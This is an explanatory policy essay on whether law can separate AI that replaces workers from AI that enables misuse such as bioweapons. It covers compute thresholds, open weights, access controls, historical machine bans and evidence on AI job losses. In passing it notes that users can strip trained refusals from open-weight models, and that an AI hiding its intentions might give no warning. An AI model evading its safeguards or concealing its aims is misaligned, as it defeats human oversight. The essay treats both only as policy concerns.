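# Prohibiting capable AI systems: can the law separate AI that replaces workers from AI that enables dangerous misuse?

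## What would be prohibited, and for which two reasons?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people ordinarily need intelligence, such as answering a customer's letter or finding the fault in a computer program. Governments have two reasons to restrict its most capable forms. The first is employment, because employers need fewer clerks and programmers when software does their work cheaply enough. The second is security, because software that can answer a biologist's hardest questions may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. These reasons call for different laws, but very often they apply to the same software. The question is whether a law can separate AI that replaces workers from AI that enables dangerous misuse, so that a government can restrict either one without restricting the other.

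### How a model comes into use

Chatbots and software agents run on general-purpose models, which are single trained AI models that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that over 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the making of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other material. At this stage they can use data filtering, which means removing selected material so that the model never learns it. They then run the remaining material through a neural network, a large set of simple, connected calculating units. Whenever the network's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. After weeks or months of adjustment, the weights hold a broad stock of information and skill. In post-training,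 developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, and teach it to refuse some requests. Finally, they combine it with a chat window, content filters and other software, and put the product on the market. Developers don't write a separate accounting or virology module at any stage, so there is no such module that a regulator could order the company to delete.

All this takes compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes a handful. Barnett also notes that the weights of the largest freely available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can find a building with 100,000 chips much more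 easily than a drive.

An agent is a model with tools: a web browser, a memory and the means to run programs. Surrounding software lets it plan a step, carry it out, check the result and plan again, with little human oversight. An agent can open the accounts, find an unpaid invoice and write to the customer, rather than just explain how to do this as a chatbot would. Bengio and colleagues point out in their chapter on biological risk that agents also let an unskilled person use specialised scientific software by typing requests in ordinary English.

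The developer also decides who gets the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Many companies keep them on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Publication lets poorer laboratories build on costly work and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and a determined user can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. At the start of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a government that acts slowly against a closed model may find that a similar one is already free to download.

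### Two capabilities and two harms

Labour-replacing capability is an AI system's ability to do paid work well and cheaply enough that an employer needs fewer people. Passing a professional examination does not prove that a system has this capability, since it may still be too unreliable or too expensive to take over the job. Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because machines do the work. A firm that dismisses nobody but stops hiring trainees for this reason has still displaced people. Labour-replacing capability does not always lead to displacement. If staff using AI produce twice as much and customers buy twice as much, the employer may keep everyone.

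Misuse-enabling capability is an AI system's ability to help someone cause grave harm on purpose, for example by designing a pathogen. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They admit that people disagree about what counts as harmful, but considering only grave harm removes much of that dispute. The danger depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as web search. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift, while one that can work out from a photograph why a laboratory culture has died may give a good deal. It gives the same help to an honest student, so specialists call such knowledge dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

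Displacement is the combined result of many lawful acts, such as an insurer automating its claims desk or a law firm taking on four trainees where it used to take ten. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, class massive job losses among the risks that arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. Displacement involves no malicious actor, and usually no misuse either, because the application that eliminates a job is often the one that produces the saving.

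Misuse on the scale that worries governments is rare and involves few people, but a single success may be catastrophic. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes models capable of bioengineering or cyber operations as "low-probability but high-impact risks". A rule against displacement has mostly succeeded if it prevents nine-tenths of it, but a rule against misuse may have failed if one would-be attacker in ten gets through.

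The harms also differ in when a government can act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, advises that security measures should follow what models can do, while workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as job losses. That seems right for pathogens, because a government that waited for observed harm would act only after people had died. It is a little too optimistic about jobs, since evidence of displacement builds up slowly and a government may recognise it late. Still, money can repair part of the damage from job loss, whereas it cannot compensate people who die in an epidemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that compensation could in principle exceed a displaced worker's former pay.

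Almost any measure against misuse also hinders honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and score a proposed measure by multiplying two ratios:

$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio} = \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses wrongly caught}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}$$

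The case for acting is stronger when the product of the Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has one misuse for every ten million ordinary uses, and that the misuse does a hundred million times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The Value Ratio is then 10, even though misuse is rare. Closing the model to everyone stops all misuses and all ordinary uses, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product is 10. An identity check that stops 90 per cent of misuses and turns away 1 per cent of ordinary uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 90, so the product is 900.

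However, the score makes the identity check look better than it is, because precision alone is a poor guide when one successful misuse would be a catastrophe. The tenth of the harm that the check still lets through is as large as the value of all the ordinary use that closure would sacrifice, so the two measures are almost equal on net.

Displacement does not fit the formula at all. The automated claims desk is both the valuable use and the harmful one, so any measure that stops the harm also stops the value. A rule might try to favour systems that assist workers over systems that replace them, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it is often hard to predict which a given system will do.

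### Where a rule can apply

A prohibition could apply at any of five points between the first plans for a model and the final harm: training, release, access, use in a workplace, and the physical steps that come after the model.

A rule on training might forbid runs above a threshold of compute or measured ability, or might require data filtering. Large training runs need large buildings, and few companies can pay for them. Barnett argues that a government worried about catastrophe should act at the training stage, because once a model exists nobody can show convincingly that every copy is gone. The drawback is that preventing a model from being trained stops it from keeping accounts as well as from designing viruses.

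Releasing a model means publishing its weights, after which the developer no longer controls them. Banning or delaying release does a great deal to limit misuse, because it keeps refusals and monitoring in place. It does much less to protect workers, because an employer can rent a model whose weights are secret and replace just as many people with it.

Access rules set who may use a model and for what. Under trusted access, a company gives sensitive abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can also keep records, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close accounts. These measures work only while the weights stay on the provider's machines. They are designed to find customers who misuse a model, and they treat an employer who wants to cut its payroll as a legitimate customer.

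A government can regulate employers instead of developers, for instance by requiring that a person make certain decisions. Such a rule addresses displacement in the workplace without restricting the model, but it would not stop a terrorist from misusing that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also object that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on models, because they cover many more actors and activities. They prefer to regulate the few companies that spend most on developing AI, covering their security and internal procedures as well as their products. This changes who must comply, but legislators would still have to specify which of a company's activities the rule restricts.

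The physical steps mainly concern misuse. Someone with a design for a pathogen still has to make it, and ordering synthetic DNA from a supplier is probably the easiest route to a modified pathogen. Suppliers can screen those orders. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that procurement and screening are the best places to deal with biological risk. Such checks place no burden on office workers or employers. They have no equivalent for office automation, since software can draft a contract without laboratory supplies, and they don't help against cyberattacks, which can be carried out entirely on computers.

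### Catching too much and catching too little

The two capabilities can occur separately or together.

| | Without misuse-enabling capability | With misuse-enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Without labour-replacing capability** | A spell checker | A tool that designs virus proteins |
| **With labour-replacing capability** | A call-centre system | A general research agent |

The call-centre system answers questions about bills and can replace a room of staff, but it doesn't help anyone make a poison. A self-driving car better than any human driver would also replace workers without helping with such an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that car as an example when discussing a different danger, loss of human control. Its reasoning, that the car is highly capable but not general, also applies to misuse in biology. The virus-protein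 designer is a biological design tool, a specialised model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules. It replaces few workers, though vaccine researchers may have good reason to want it. The research agent reads papers, plans experiments and writes up results, so it can do a graduate's job and also provide skills that an untrained attacker lacks.

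A single system can span two cells, because companies often build customer-service products on another company's general-purpose model. The product belongs in the call-centre cell and the model in the research agent's cell, so a regulator who examines only one will misjudge the other.

A rule can catch too much, by covering systems that do not pose the harm in question, or too little, by missing systems that do. If weapons were the only worry, a ban on every system that replaces labour would catch too much, because it would remove the call-centre system along with the research agent. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute thresholds catch too little, because adversaries can get weapon-relevant abilities from task-specific systems on widely available hardware. For example, the drug-discovery program that Anderljung and Hazell discuss, which its makers used to design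 toxins, ran on a 2015 laptop.

The same threshold can cover ordinary models and miss capable ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross any fixed threshold. A smaller model below the threshold may match a larger one if it has more time to work on each question. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many bigger models at programming and almost certainly fell below the threshold that legislators most often proposed.

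Filters on individual requests have the same problem. An image generator that blocks the word "breast" refuses to draw a swimmer doing breaststroke, yet may still produce a bloody scene for a user who asks for a horse in a puddle of red liquid. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem cannot be fixed, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. The same persuasive email may be marketing or fraud. But email is an example that favours their argument, because companies send persuasive messages every day, while very few people have a lawful need to make a virus spread faster. Anderljung and Hazell accept restrictions on capabilities in such cases, where the harm is very large, later defences are weak and a well-targeted measure exists.

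Even sorting every system correctly into the four cells would miss dangers that arise when systems are used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a powerful agent that has no dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Either might pass inspection alone, but someone who can use both has an agent able to act on the data.

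## Could a government hold back AI to protect jobs?

European rulers banned labour-saving machines several times before the Industrial Revolution because they feared what unemployed workers might do. At least one ban formally remained in force for eighty years. A government can therefore hold back a technology to protect jobs. Whether it could do so with AI depends on why rulers gave up such bans and on how much of the technology one country can control.

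### Rulers who banned machines

The most famous case, Elizabeth I's refusal to patent William Lee's knitting machine, is probably a legend. Lee invented the machine, called the stocking frame, in 1589, and the queen supposedly refused the patent because the machine would make beggars of her subjects who knitted by hand. The World Bank repeated the words attributed to her in its *World Development Report* for 2019. The economist Timothy Taylor followed the Bank's footnote to a history of Leicester but could not find the quotation there (*The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine*, Conversable Economist, 2019). The historian Joan Thirsk traced the story to old stocking knitters whose recollections a writer took down in 1831, and she knew of no document that supports it (quoted in *Why Nations Fail*, Merchants and Mechanics, 2017). In any case, nobody stopped the machine. London had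 400 to 500 frames by 1644, and England had 14,000 by 1750.

The ribbon loom is a better precedent. It wove four to six ribbons at once, and Karl Marx listed the measures against it in *Capital*. His earliest case is hearsay from an Italian abbé, who in 1579 repeated a story that the mayor of Danzig had ordered the inventor's secret murder some fifty years before. In Leiden, where weavers first used the loom in 1629, riots forced the town council to prohibit it. Holland's government restricted it in several further decrees, then allowed it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and an imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany. Hamburg's senate ordered the loom burned in public, which Today in Science History also records. Emperor Charles VI renewed the edict in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

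These bans probably worked less well than their dates suggest. The emperor would have had little reason to renew the edict if everyone had obeyed it, and the word "openly" suggests that some Saxon weavers had used the loom quietly before 1765. The edict also had no force in Holland, where weavers could lawfully use the loom more than a century before their Saxon competitors.

Historians disagree about how typical such episodes were. Much of the argument concerns guilds, the associations of craftsmen that controlled entry to a trade. Epstein (1998) argued that guilds encouraged invention, mostly without meaning to, because they supported training. Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that guilds harmed both skills and innovation, and that industry flourished where they decayed. Pfister, who studied the ribbon loom itself, accepts in *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*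 (2008) that guilds fought new techniques under specific circumstances, but thinks the point is "easily overgeneralised". On Pfister's reading, a ban required favourable conditions as well as opposition from weavers.

### Why Britain protected the machines instead

English workers attacked machines long before the Luddites, the machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816. According to History Cooperative, attackers dismantled James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once, in 1767. In 1779 a mob around Blackburn destroyed every jenny with more than 24 spindles, in effect enforcing a size limit on the machines.

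Parliament took the owners' side. In 1788 it passed a law to punish people who wrecked stocking frames, the invention Elizabeth had supposedly refused to patent. Over the same decades it repealed older laws against certain labour-saving machines, as Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* recounts, and in 1799 it outlawed trade unions and collective bargaining. Workers who could not lawfully negotiate broke machines to put pressure on employers. In February 1812 Parliament made destroying a stocking frame a capital crime, and dozens of Luddites were hanged, according to Atlas Obscura.

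Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies automation, attributes the reversal to a change in the dangers that rulers faced. For centuries the most immediate danger was unrest at home. New machines brought rulers little benefit and might provoke riots, so the ruling class usually sided with workers. As late as the start of the 19th century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology, according to *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's work published by the think tank FEPS. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Frey argues that competition between states changed the British government's priorities. A country that held its industry back would lose trade, and in time power, to rivals that did not, and this danger came to outweigh the danger of riots. The Luddites also could not vote against the government, because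 they had no political rights, as Frey notes in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* (2019).

British export policy fits this account. In the late 18th century, Parliament protected machines at home while restricting the export of textile machinery and designs and forbidding skilled textile workers to emigrate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion*. Parliament would have had little reason to impose these restrictions unless it expected rivals to want the technology.

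The economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente offer a rival explanation in VoxEU's *Unleashing growth*. They argue that workers can block a machine only when it is worth adopting but not worth a fight. Let $\pi$ be what a firm would gain from the machine after paying for its development, and let $R$ be the cost of overcoming the workers' resistance. Blocking then succeeds when

$$0 < \pi < R$$

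In a small market with weak competition, $\pi$ is negative, so firms have no reason to adopt the machine and workers have nothing to resist. In a medium-sized market, the machine would be profitable, but not by enough for firms to defeat a guild. In a large market, $\pi$ exceeds $R$, and firms can either defeat the guild themselves or persuade the government to do it. The theory predicts that guilds would be most common in medium-sized cities, and Desmet and Parente find this pattern in 55 Italian cities between the 14th and 19th centuries. The test is indirect, because a city could have a guild that never blocked anything. Desmet and Parente dispute what they describe as a growing consensus that Enlightenment thinkers ended the blocking by persuading society that innovation benefits everyone.

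Rivalry between states and the size of the market both favour adopting AI. Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that four companies planned to spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026 alone. A good deal of money is therefore available to overcome resistance. The main difference from 1812 is that the people at risk can vote.

### What a state can reach today

A government has more power over AI than the emperor had over ribbon looms, at least while companies are training models, because the data centres that house the chips are too large to hide. According to Sanders, the one Meta is building in Louisiana will be the size of Manhattan and use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes. A government can refuse a data centre a permit or a grid connection, restrict chip sales, and order companies on its soil to stop training a model or selling access to one.

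A government has no power to hold back AI in a laboratory abroad, or model weights that people have already downloaded. The United States once banned the export of strong encryption software, but the software left the country anyway.

This gap matters less for jobs than for misuse. A terrorist who has a forbidden model will use it, but a bank probably won't, because it has auditors, a licence to protect and former employees who would report it. Even an imperfectly enforced ban could therefore keep most large employers from automating their offices. The ban would instead fail through trade, because a firm in a country without one could do the accounts for less and sell the service across the border. The government would then have to restrict foreign services as well as domestic AI, or the jobs would be lost anyway.

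### Who wants restriction, and who resists

The public has long liked the idea of limiting automation. In 2019 Frey cited a Pew Research survey in which 85 per cent of Americans supported policies to restrict the rise of robots. The survey is old and concerns robots, and the support people express in surveys may be weak. Frey also reported, from research with Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, that Donald Trump's 2016 gains over Mitt Romney's 2012 result were largest in the communities that had adopted the most robots. This is a correlation, and those communities differed in other ways too, but it suggests that anger about automation can change votes without leading to restrictions, since Trump is now the most prominent opponent of holding AI back.

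Sanders made the fullest case for restriction in a speech to the Senate on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). He cited a report he had released, which found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade, including 64 per cent of accounting jobs and 89 per cent of fast-food jobs. He also quoted industry leaders, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who had predicted that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Sanders asked how workers could retrain if the jobs they retrained for were disappearing too, and proposed a moratorium on new data centres so that democracy could catch up.

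Parts of this evidence are weak. The 100 million figure is a projection of how many jobs machines could replace, not how many employers will choose to replace, and executives raising money have reason to make big promises. Sanders conceded that they might be exaggerating. His firmest evidence was a Stanford paper that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. That decline is much smaller than the forecast losses.

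Jobs were only one of his reasons. The same speech covered children's friendships with chatbots, electricity and the possible loss of human control over AI. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human thinking across domains. Sanders named different dangers to reporters this time, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, a pandemic, and threats to democracy and the financial system. Perhaps he thought catastrophe made a better case for a ban than unemployment.

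Trump treats AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the United Nations General Assembly that same week, and he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues more mildly that governments that fail to take this opportunity risk falling behind, and that the disadvantage compounds. The argument is a modern version of Frey's account of Britain. Sanders rejected its premise in February, saying "That is not a race anyone should win" of a contest to eliminate millions of jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet.

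China has restrained its own employers' use of AI, which weakens the claim that a country that does so will lose the AI race. *China's biggest weakness on AI* (Frey, 2026, The Korea Times) describes several examples. In April 2026 a Chinese court ruled that an AI firm could not lawfully dismiss an employee simply because it had automated his role. Regulators then reportedly suspended new licences for driverless vehicles after a mass robotaxi failure in Wuhan, where cab drivers had long petitioned against them. State media have also criticised companies that contemplate AI layoffs. These measures do not refute the claim, because they all concern the use of AI at work, while Trump's race is mainly about who has the strongest model. A country can still train the strongest model it can while protecting its cab drivers.

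Some people in the AI industry also want to slow down, for a different reason. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

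These proposals are based on safety concerns and would do little to protect a clerk's job. A 90-day wait gives testers time to look for dangerous behaviour, but it is too short for anyone to retrain for a new profession, and employers could keep automating with the models already on sale. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". This is when an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit, usually because established firms can afford to comply with rules that would put a newcomer out of business. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would gain if compliance were too expensive for smaller rivals, but a self-interested company may still be right that a model needs testing.

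### Could anger over jobs carry a lasting ban?

In *Automation and its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) ask how the world could arrive at a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, which they think humanity may need to survive. People who fear catastrophe from AI have arguments but few voters, so they propose joining that group with people who fear for their jobs, who may soon be a large voting bloc.

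Sterri and Skjelbred start from a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings that rally support for a ban. They doubt that this would work. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one may come too late, and a system that hides its intentions may give no warning at all. Job loss is harder to explain away. If AI replaces people faster than they can retrain, unemployment rises, and some workers give up on retraining because they expect a machine to take the next job too. Unions have members in many countries and know how to organise them, and small businesses that fear ruin might join. Together they could demand that governments freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens employment. The freeze would also protect humanity from more dangerous systems as a side effect.

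Only a sudden shock produces the anger that the argument relies on. When displacement is slow, new jobs have time to appear, politicians can ease discontent with small concessions, and those who lose out blame themselves for not having learned new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that someone who wants the ban might therefore have to oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and income support in the short run, and even help automation along. They call such a strategy "ethically dubious" at the least. They also doubt that its supporters could keep it secret, and workers who discovered it would be unlikely to trust those supporters again.

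It might also add to the danger it aims to reduce. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment among educated people could increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities, just as capable models become widely available. Such unemployment could also bring to power authoritarian governments, which might be less willing to cooperate on a global ban.

Workers also don't need the ban on development that Sterri and Skjelbred want. The weavers of Leiden wanted the ribbon loom kept out of the workshops, which didn't require a ban on research into looms. A union can likewise protect its members by keeping AI out of certain jobs while laboratories go on building stronger models. Sterri and Skjelbred think a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous, because investors would wait for it to collapse and then release far more capable systems all at once. They may be right,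 but to convince the unions they would have to win the argument about safety, which the appeal to jobs was supposed to make unnecessary.

If they succeed and governments impose the full ban, there will still be an obvious counter-offer, which is to allow AI and compensate the workers who lose income. In an invented example, AI would earn its owners and customers an extra $100 billion a year and cost workers $60 billion in wages. A government could tax $70 billion of the gain and give it to the workers, who would be $10 billion better off than under the ban, while everyone else would keep $30 billion. Whenever the gain exceeds the loss, some payment of this kind leaves both sides better off than the ban, provided that workers care only about income and believe they will be paid.

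There is some historical evidence for this. From 1601 England's Old Poor Law required parishes to support able-bodied people without work. Frey cites research by Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, who found that counties with more poor relief per head had fewer riots as industry spread. Those counties may have been calmer for other reasons, so the finding is only suggestive. Companies already make similar bargains on a small scale. When the German software firm SAP reorganised around AI in 2024 and cut about 8,000 positions, it set aside €2.2 billion for voluntary departures and early retirement. By one estimate, that was more than three years' pay for each affected worker in Europe. Sterri and Skjelbred appear to accept that such support can help, since they list a universal basic income among the measures that might keep anger from building.

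The ban could still stay in place if workers did not trust the offer of payments. Frey notes that unemployment insurance in the United States reaches a shrinking share of the unemployed. China's public social spending is about 10 per cent of its economic output, less than half the average for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Workers might also reason that a ban preserves their bargaining power, whereas once machines do the work they can no longer strike, and a later government could cut the payments without much fear. Another obstacle is that work, as Sanders told the Senate, gives people purpose and a connection to others, which payments do not replace.

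In a country like Denmark, which combines weak job protection with generous unemployment benefits and retraining, compensating workers replaced by AI would probably end a ban passed to protect jobs. It might not do so in the United States. Compensation would not weaken the case for a ban to prevent misuse, because a model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous after the government has paid the workers it replaced. Anyone who wanted the ban to last in order to prevent misuse would have to write that purpose into the law from the start and find voters who would still defend it after the payments began.

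## Would slower automation leave workers better off?

A government has to know which workers lost income to AI if it wants to compensate them, and that AI is harming workers if it wants to slow AI down for their sake. By late 2026, economists could see that young Americans were finding it harder to get into office work, but they could not say how much of the difficulty was due to AI.

### The missing office jobs

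The largest figure, about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs in the US, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published the report in November 2026 with RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains how the researchers calculated the figure. If white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005 to 2019 growth path, the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap is mostly due to employers not hiring people rather than dismissing them.

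A comparison with a trend cannot identify a cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The fall also began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, which makes it harder to blame AI alone. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that these sectors started cutting jobs long before AI threatened wider losses. A smaller finding in the report points more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

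*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the Stanford study that Sanders cited in the Senate. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment grew by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

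Several details suggest that AI is partly responsible. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, and it does not appear where they use AI mainly to assist them. It also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, or adjust for interest rates and remote work. However, education accounts for much of the gap. Young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI may be hurting graduate occupations. Or AI may be hurting them because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. The researchers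 say in a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), that they cannot yet settle the question.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), published by the US Census Bureau, rates each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates took before language models spread, so the rating does not change when later graduates respond to AI by taking other work. It reports that initial employment among the most exposed graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

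These American studies all infer AI use from the kind of work people do, whereas Denmark's statistics office asks firms whether they use it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms that did not use it, measuring each firm's employment against its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen about 11 per cent further below trend than at the other firms. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less. Large adopters kept their total headcount on trend but moved staff out of occupations exposed to AI. Even this comparison cannot prove that AI was the cause, since a manager who already plans to keep the firm small may buy AI as part of that plan. The shortfall was also too small to show in total Danish employment.

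Studies of unemployment find little effect from AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US household survey for June to August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to explain the weak job market for young graduates.

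These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop does not raise the unemployment rate, but she is missing from the payroll count of young programmers and earns less. A household survey also contains few recent graduates, so it can easily miss a moderate change. AI is probably one reason fewer young people get into office occupations, but nobody has shown that it has reduced overall employment.

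### Two years or eight

The speed of automation matters because every occupation loses some workers anyway. Suppose an occupation has 1,000,000 workers, and 5 per cent of those still employed leave each year. AI eliminates 400,000 posts in equal yearly cuts, and employers hire nobody until the cuts are complete.

If the cuts take two years, employers must cut 200,000 jobs each year. In the first year, 50,000 people leave voluntarily, so employers lay off 150,000. In the second, 40,000 of the remaining 800,000 leave and employers lay off 160,000, which brings total layoffs to 310,000. If the cuts take eight years, employers must cut only 50,000 jobs a year. Voluntary departures cover the whole cut in the first year. After that, fewer people leave each year because fewer remain, so layoffs rise by 2,500 a year and reach 17,500 in the eighth. Total layoffs are 70,000.

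The slower schedule shifts much of the harm to people who have not started work. Before the cuts, employers hired 50,000 entrants a year to replace leavers. With the two-year schedule, they start hiring again in the third year, at 30,000 a year, but with the eight-year schedule they hire nobody for the whole period.

| Over eight years | Cuts take two years | Cuts take eight years |
|---|---|---|
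| Workers dismissed | 310,000 | 70,000 |
| Entrants hired | 180,000 | 0 |
| Openings lost, compared with no cuts | 220,000 | 400,000 |

Slower automation saves 240,000 people from dismissal but closes the occupation to 180,000 more entrants. This is probably a good trade if the entrants have warning, because a 50-year-old bookkeeper with a mortgage has more to lose than a 19-year-old student who can still choose another course. It is a worse trade if many occupations close to entrants at the same time, because the student then has no better occupation to train for.

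Some of the lost openings would also have led to other jobs. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck describes "Gateway" occupations, such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service agent, which people in low-paid work use as a step towards better pay. Half of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are Gateway occupations. Heck adds that AI may reduce what people learn in the jobs that remain, and thinks this may matter more than the number of openings.

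The result depends heavily on how many people leave each year. If 10 per cent left annually, the eight-year schedule would require no layoffs, and employers could keep hiring throughout. A government could therefore do a lot for workers by slowing cuts in occupations with high turnover or many people near retirement, but much less in those where most workers are in their thirties and like their work.

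A slower schedule also gives training courses time to take everyone who needs them. If the courses for these workers have 40,000 places a year, they need nearly eight years to take 310,000 people. On the eight-year schedule, each worker can start without waiting. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, that 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. Their range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how this affects demand for labour. Only about one in seven of these workers could make the move with little or no retraining.

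### Why firms might automate too fast

None of this proves that a government should intervene. If an employer gains more from automating now than its workers lose, a delay wastes money that could have gone to the workers. Economists have looked for reasons employers might still automate too quickly.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) present a model in which firms automate faster than is efficient. It assumes that displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can borrow only a little in the meantime, and Beraja and Zorzi consider both assumptions realistic. For example, using invented figures, a clerk's pay might drop from $40,000 to $20,000 for three years and then rise to $50,000 for the rest of her career. She gains over her lifetime, and if she could borrow against her later income, she would hardly notice the bad years. But no bank will lend to her on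 those terms, so she sells her house. Firms automate too fast because they don't take such losses into account.

The government in this model can tax automation but cannot fully make up for the missing loans. Its best policy is to slow automation considerably, even if it does not aim to redistribute from rich to poor. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that this would raise welfare by 4 per cent. The tax can be temporary, because after roughly 40 years the displaced workers have found other work or retired, and younger people have trained for occupations less exposed to automation.

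Two earlier papers support a tax on robots because of inequality. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider a government that wants to help people who do routine work but cannot identify them from their tax returns. A high income tax would discourage skilled people from earning as much. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap directly, because robots compete with routine workers. In the model, people already in routine work cannot change occupation, but the next generation can take robots into account when choosing one. The best policy is therefore to tax robots until the present generation of routine workers has retired.

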